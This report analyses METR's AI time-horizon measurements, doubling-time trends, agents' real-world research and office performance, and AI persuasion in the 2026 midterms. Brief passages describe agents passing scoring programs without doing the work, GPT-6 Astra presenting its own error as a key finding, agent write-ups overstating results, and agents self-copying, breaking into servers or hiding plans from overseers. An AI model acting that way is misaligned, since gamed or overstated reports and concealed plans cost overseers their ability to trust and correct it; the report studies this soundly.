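Next, METR runs an agent on each task, usually six or eight times, and marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes, because an agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work.

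Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length. Task length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 minutes counts the same as going from 5 to 10 hours. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

### The formula, worked for GPT-5

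The curve has the following equation, which is a rearrangement of the one METR publishes:

`p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)`

- `p(t)` is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human t minutes.
- `h` is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.
- `β` sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

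Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

`t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)`

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4.

METR first measured GPT-5 in August 2025, on version 1.0 of the suite, and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve, in which the chance of success on a task of t minutes is 1/(1 + (t/137)^β). For that chance to be 80% at 25 minutes, (25/137)^β must equal 1/4, so β is log 4 ÷ log(137/25), or about 0.81. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, (480/137)^0.81 is about 2.8, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.8), or roughly 26%.

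| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Making a task three and a half times as long as the horizon only halves the chance of success, and on this curve GPT-5 should occasionally finish a task that takes a person a full week. Because the curve is so gradual, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

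The bottom rows of the table are also less reliable than the middle ones, because version 1.0 contained 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only six of them.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, though people often take it to mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon. The *MirrorCode* agent's 19 days of work did not show a 19-day horizon, because running for a long time is not evidence of success.

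A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent always solves half of them, or that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5's results were a mix of the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with some failures but not others.

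METR's contractors are also new to each task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. METR thinks their completion times are probably longer than a professional who does the work every day would need. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day on a familiar project.

### Readings from 2019 to early 2026

METR has measured models going back to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, which had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. By the end of 2025 the longest horizon was around five hours. The table gives 50% horizons with 95% confidence intervals.

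| Model | Year | Version 1.0 of the suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 2025 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
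| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

A horizon is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the task suite produced it. When METR moved to version 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly to include more long tasks and to fix confusing instructions or faulty scoring. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. If its curve kept the same slope, its predicted chance of completing an eight-hour task would rise from 26% to about 34%. The horizon of the older GPT-4 fell by about a third. Both shifts are within the original confidence intervals, but they are large compared with the gaps between successive models.

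METR also revised its figure for Opus 4.6 after publication. It first estimated 14 hours 30 minutes, in February 2026. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve too shallow. This had overstated the strongest models' chances on very long tasks and so inflated their 50% horizons (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 11 hours 59 minutes.

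### A suite that ran out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model nearly always solves and some that it nearly always fails. The newsletter Understanding AI uses this to explain the very wide interval around Opus 4.6's estimate, since the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Version 1.1 of the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as the previous version, but none is longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

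The interval is lopsided for the same reason. Its lower end is less than half the estimate, while its upper end is more than five times it. There were enough successes to make a three-hour horizon implausible, but too few failures on very long tasks to rule out a horizon of several days.

Because there is so little data on the longest tasks, the result also depends on choices about which analysts could reasonably disagree. METR tried several alternatives.

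| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes |
|---|---|
| Use other plausible curve shapes | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Cap every human time at 8 hours | Roughly 10% to 15% lower |
| Correct for random error in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible |

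Nearly all of these changes lower the estimate, so 12 hours was more likely too high than too low as a measure of the model's performance on this suite. However, none of them clearly moves the estimate outside the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis method.

In the third row, the model has a better record but a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. A logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which also raises it at the long end. Without the trivial failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. The gap between the two horizons therefore depends partly on failures in easy tasks.

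The drop without public tasks came almost entirely from five research engineering tasks. It could mean that the model had seen the answers, but METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind in general. METR thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

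In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. By August it had not listed horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says its capacity is limited and it publishes a figure only when it is confident in it, so a model's absence from the chart is not evidence that progress had slowed.

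### Longer tasks in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next major update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and it found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

By then, the leading models had moved well past the old 16-hour limit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it doubles about 3.3 times a year, which is about tenfold annual growth.

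"About a work week" is a round number, less precise than 11 hours 59 minutes, but it fits the earlier measurements. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 40 hours in August. This agreement is useful because the two figures come from different task suites, and the second suite has tasks long enough to test for a work-week horizon.

### How the doubling time fell

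METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the task horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are much shorter. Newsroom America and Faisal both attribute a four-month doubling time to the original chart, but that figure comes from later work on newer models.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Version 1.0 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
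| Since 2023 | Version 1.0 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Version 1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.0 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | New suite | About 110 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |

Within either version of the task suite, the doubling time gets shorter as older models are excluded, as it would if progress had really accelerated. But for models since 2023, the doubling time also fell from 165 days to 131 only because METR changed the tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizons of GPT-4 and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper. METR regards version 1.1 as the better suite but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

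The shortest doubling-time estimates are also the least certain. They come from few models over a short period, so one strong release near the end or one weak release near the beginning can change them substantially. The 89-day estimate was probably too short to use as a forecast, and the November estimate is longer. There is stronger evidence for some acceleration. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought that developers' much heavier use of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, so he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without a very large jump.

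METR's method does not force the trend to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates a model's horizon without using its release date, so the pattern appears only when the results are plotted against time. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because there was no sign of slowing from which to estimate the level.

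### Cotra's forecast

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her central estimate was 24 hours, which allowed for some acceleration beyond the long-run trend. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours.

By 5 March, Cotra considered this forecast much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could build tasks to measure it.

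The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was weak evidence on its own, since their intervals overlap. Cotra also relied on tasks agents had completed outside METR's suite, such as writing a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Later figures support her revision. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is already at the top of her January range, and doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February would give around 90 hours by the end of December.

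### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on METR's estimates of how long people need for the tasks. These estimates are rough, and someone who doubts them might also doubt the whole trend. In METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four.

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times. It allowed for tasks with few attempts, tasks that nobody completed, and the failed attempts that METR leaves out.

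The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons moved much more:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. People who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished it, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are.
- If METR's engineers were all faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as one engineer usually differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12 hours could then really be 5 hours or 28.

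An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor changes every horizon but not the doubling time. On version 1.1, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of 91. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the true horizons would be 1.75 and 160 minutes, and the factor would still be 91.

An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. Those two models came out about 32 months apart, and their horizons differ by a factor of 91, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every five months. If the times for short tasks were right but those for long tasks were overestimated by a factor of two, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 160 minutes, and there would be only 5.5 doublings, each taking nearly six months. METR suspects an error in this direction, because the longest times in any noisy set of measurements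 tend to be overestimates.

ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction, which cannot be tested with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, those engineers would have finished sooner than a typical expert, and the measured lengths of the long tasks would be too short. True growth would then be faster than the chart shows. Records of which engineer attempted which task would help settle this. Until then, the growth rate is more trustworthy than the estimate of any one model's horizon, and a claim that a horizon is 12 hours rather than 8 or 20 deserves little weight.

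This check covers errors in measuring how long people take. It does not show that each doubling is an equally large step in ability, and Nguyen and Fithian dispute that claim for short tasks.

### Other domains

The trend could still be specific to programming, since AI companies have put great effort into training models to write code. When METR estimated horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If an agent had a 40-hour horizon in software, for example, a horizon a hundred times shorter in another field would be 24 minutes.

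As in the reanalysis, the pace of growth is more consistent than the length of the horizon. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of software tasks created the trend. But a horizon measured on software is weak evidence of what an agent can do elsewhere, particularly in work that needs judgement, where models remain weaker.

### When tasks take weeks

A horizon also depends on how precisely the task is specified. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was 12 hours, Cotra thought agents could already do tasks of more than a hundred hours if the specification was extremely exact. Rebuilding gotree is such a task, because the agent could compare its copy with a fixed set of correct outputs and never had to decide what the program should do. Its success on a job of several weeks therefore doesn't contradict METR's much shorter horizons from the same period.

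Cotra also doubts that the unit will keep its meaning as tasks get longer. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a month of programming is easier to divide, and a project requiring several years of work nearly always has parts that different people can do at once. Many very long tasks may be collections of shorter ones, which would not count as long under METR's rule.

If all long projects could be divided this way, agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, and others would carry it out and keep records, so that no single agent had to remember everything. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written records don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But she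 expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap to run and will document their work in far more detail than people have the patience for.

One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need to complete it. A job that takes one engineer a year but would take a well-organised team a month would then count as a one-month task.

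## How autonomous AI performs on real work

As Understanding AI points out, the tasks behind METR's time horizons are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Most jobs also include poorly specified work and results that only a colleague can judge. Agents do far worse on such work than their time horizons suggest. Yet small teams have used agents to rebuild programs of more than half a million lines in days or months. Much of the difference depends on whether a computer can check the result.

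### Tasks that need judgement

A judgement task is one that an expert has to assess because a computer can't score it. Kinniment and colleagues included several in METR's November 2026 update, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

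Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These results are hard to reconcile, but they could both be true if the bar marks competent work and METR wants more than competence before it runs a test.

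Either way, models have improved at this task within a year, but the grades are verbal, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Epoch AI's own office work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

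The models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who didn't know how the experiment worked could easily have believed it.

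Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of them lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

The test is stricter than it looks because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping mastered tasks, the average score could stay flat while models take over more of the work.

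A related experiment, described in Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. A computer can measure whether a training method works, so the lack of an automatic check does not explain this failure. The agents had to come up with methods worth trying, and each attempt cost money.

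### What the AI companies see inside

AI companies have the best records of agents doing real research because their staff delegate work to agents all day. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough calculations from those rates.

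| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation uses METR's curve, which can be rearranged as (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, where p is the success rate on tasks of length t and h is the 50% horizon. Suppose the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.83 and 5.66 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. For October, 1/p − 1 is 1.17 for the shorter tasks and 1.86 for the longer ones. Doubling the task length therefore multiplies 1/p − 1 by 1.58, which makes β about 0.66. The 50% horizon is then 2.83 ÷ 1.17^(1/0.66), or 2.2 hours, and the 80% horizon is 2.2 × (1/4)^(1/0.66), or 0.27 hours.

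On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are unreliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data. The trend is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may simply have learned which tasks to delegate.

OpenAI had announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a two-hour horizon. The October curve gives about a 17% chance of finishing a task of three working days unaided, so an agent could complete some of these tasks and still fail most of them. Human direction would raise the odds.

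Success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve checking on a model's training, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* (龙), an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, breaks down the September data by activity. Between January and August, agents' output grew most in writing research and infrastructure code, followed by technical help and review. Deciding what to work on, or whether to continue a project, remained a tiny part of their output.

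OpenAI's researchers still value the agents. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, staff complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

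Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) relays a Google DeepMind report that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. A count of lines written by AI doesn't measure who decides what the code should do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a looser measure, an index of how much work its model Claude leads under supervision. The index is based on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude also produced the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the rise.

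Agents can speed up research even when they finish little of it alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

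METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

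### Naam's critique of the benchmark trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the company data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares the 80% horizons those forecasts imply with the horizons inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, is off by factors of 111 and 114 respectively. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

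Dividing 26.7 hours by those last two factors gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from its success rates, so the OpenAI half of the comparison holds up reasonably well.

The benchmark half is less reliable. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting ECI scores into METR horizons, not from a METR measurement. In February, METR estimated an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Opus 4.6. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks, about twice as fast as the doubling every 3.6 months reported in November.

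If the latest models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and their success rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did, their 80% horizon is about 7 hours, or 36 times 12 minutes. A factor of 33 is therefore believable for the gap at 80% success, but a factor of 133 is probably much too high.

Even the smaller factor depends on measuring at 80% success. At 50%, the gap is between 40 hours and the 2.2 hours calculated for OpenAI, a factor of 18. Naam also argues that the gap is widening quickly, which is true at 80%, where OpenAI's horizon barely grew. At 50%, one horizon doubles every five months and the other every 3.6 months, so the ratio between them grows by only about half over seven months.

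Some of what remains reflects differences in measurement:

- METR times contractors who are new to each task, while a company's researchers know their own code. If newcomers would need twice as long for OpenAI's tasks, the true gap is half as large.
- Real assignments can be impossible, for instance because the idea behind them is wrong. If that were true of a fifth of tasks at every length, even a perfect agent could never do better than 80%. Naam's article responds to this objection, as well as to the suggestions that ECI is a poor basis for the comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals.
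- An 80% horizon of about 10 minutes falls where task length matters least. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If company tasks behave similarly, a small change in success rates could move OpenAI's horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the factor of 33 to 13.

After these allowances, a gap of roughly tenfold is still likely. OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. Naam is right that forecasters can't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer could assign without supervision. The exact multiples depend too much on these choices to use in a forecast.

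### Rewrites and machine-checked proofs

The best evidence that agents can handle very long projects comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), this engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the project would once have taken a team a year or two.

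Mathematics offers similar cases. Software called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof, but someone must first translate it into a formal language, which is slow work for people. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The company Axiom Math then did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff finished in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

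These projects are far longer than anything in METR's suite, but they don't contradict the company data. People supervised all four, so none would count as a success under OpenAI's rule against human intervention. They are also known because they worked, whereas OpenAI's percentages include failures. And in each case the agents worked from an existing program or proof that determined what the finished product had to do, whereas Epoch's tasks leave the model to work that out.

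Having an automatic check matters even more than having an example to copy. OpenAI's October release of AI-produced mathematics included formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A proof checker immediately rejects a step with the wrong sign. Without one, such an error can carry into later results until a person notices it.

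### Running a business

Running a business is a good example of an open-ended goal, because the agent has to decide what to sell and to whom. There is little evidence of how well agents do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the writer Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business, among other ambitious requests, and afterwards called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and "jagged" means excellent at some tasks and poor at others. One enthusiast's trials can show that an agent is able to do something, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would outperform a person with the same budget.

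Profit is easy to count, but it arrives late and depends partly on luck. An agent that misprices its product may not see the effect for weeks, and then it has to work out whether the price was the cause. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the answer limit suggests how an agent could get this wrong, because the model treated the effect of its own error as a fact about the world.

### Why checkable work advances faster

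AI performs better in programming and mathematics than in other work mainly because of how it is trained. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score a program or a proof within seconds, millions of times over. An expert may need an hour to assess a research plan, and proving it right or wrong may take months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and gives this kind of training as a likely explanation. AI companies have also deliberately targeted those subjects, which explains part of the gap.

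Checks also help while the agent is working. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of completing the whole project. If a test exposes every failed step and the agent gets a second try with the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the project 82% of the time. Steps in real projects are not independent, but the example shows how the same agent can have a much longer horizon on work it can test as it goes.

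Developers could try to extend the same training to judgement tasks by having a model grade the work. However, METR's philosophy task suggests that models do not yet grade as well as people, and a model trained on flawed grades could learn to produce work that only looks right to the grader.

Slower progress on judgement is only partly reassuring about safety, because success at some dangerous tasks is easy to check. An agent that tries to break into a server or copy itself to a new machine learns almost at once whether it has succeeded, and can try again. Keeping a plan hidden from overseers for months gives much poorer feedback, since the agent may not learn that someone has become suspicious until they act on it, when it may be too late to try again.

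## How much AI persuasion is found outside experiments

Tadepalli looked for signs that AI models persuade people as well in ordinary life as in experiments, and found almost none in the 2026 US midterm elections, in foreign influence operations or on social media. Campaigns, companies and governments can all use the models that beat champion debaters, so some signs should have appeared by now if the models were that persuasive. Some parts of this argument are much weaker than others because their evidence concerns a different ability from the one the experiments measured.

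### AI advertisements in the midterms

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Tadepalli takes this figure from a late October release by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. The project finds AI ads through news coverage, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring for AI visuals. By 4 September it had counted 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, and it warned that this was an undercount (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so a search for disclaimers would miss most of them.

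Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That implies a 2024 figure below about $62,000, so the ratio mainly reflects how little AI advertising anyone had counted before.

Most of these ads supported Republicans, who then lost badly. Tadepalli attributes about 90% of the spending to Republicans, while Deck attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. Both could be right, since spending and ad counts are different measures. Tadepalli adds that the campaigns admitted the ads had not worked very well. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, who won the Senate race in Texas, was one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, realistic fake videos of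 people doing or saying things they never did.

The ads provide little evidence about the ability that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. AI produced the pictures, but campaign staff presumably chose the message, and viewers could not argue with it or ask questions. Making an attack ad more cheaply does not obviously make it more convincing. The Republican defeat does not show that the ads had no effect, since the party might have lost by more without them.

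### Chatbots that text voters

Text-message chatbots are much closer to the experiments because they hold conversations. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published days before the election. The article also describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but had chatbots text voters.

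Figures from Wisconsin are similar. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a virtual assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded. Taylor won easily, so we can't tell from the result whether the assistant helped.

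Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells AI texting, gives a response rate of 5% to 10% in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But Santalucia says the firm's 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Both figures could be true if many people replied only to ask the firm to stop, or if the firm texted each person several times. CMOtech reports company figures for a fundraising campaign in which 2% of nearly 71,000 texts got a response.

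| Campaign | Texts sent or people reached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed campaign, reported by Tadepalli | Not given | 1.7% of voters |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court election | 1.1 million people | About 0.9% of voters |
| Vector Political's clients | 2.5 million texts | About 1 conversation per 100 texts |
| Fundraising campaign | 71,000 texts | 2% of texts |

These rates mostly measure how people feel about texts from campaigns. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first message and that the AI takes over only if the voter replies. A more persuasive model could not raise the response to a first message written by a person. A woman in Cleveland told NPR she received up to five political texts a day and found them very annoying. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, said texting worked until campaigns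 overused it.

### From one conversation to a population

A simple calculation shows how much the low response rate matters:

`average effect on everyone targeted = reach × effect per conversation × share that lasts`

Reach here means the share of targeted people who enter a conversation. In the first two experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, AI moved attitudes by about 14 points. If 1.7% of voters reply and each moves by 14 points, the average shift across everyone targeted is 0.017 × 14, or 0.24 points, before the effect fades. The table changes one factor at a time. Its durability figures are the shares of the effect that remained at the one-month and ten-month follow-ups.

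| Assumption | Reach | Effect per conversation | Share that lasts | Average effect on everyone targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 1.7% | 14 points | 100% | 0.24 points |
| One month later | 1.7% | 14 points | 39% | 0.09 points |
| Ten months later | 1.7% | 14 points | 14% | 0.03 points |
| A persuader half as strong again | 1.7% | 21 points | 100% | 0.36 points |
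| A perfect persuader | 1.7% | 49 points | 100% | 0.83 points |
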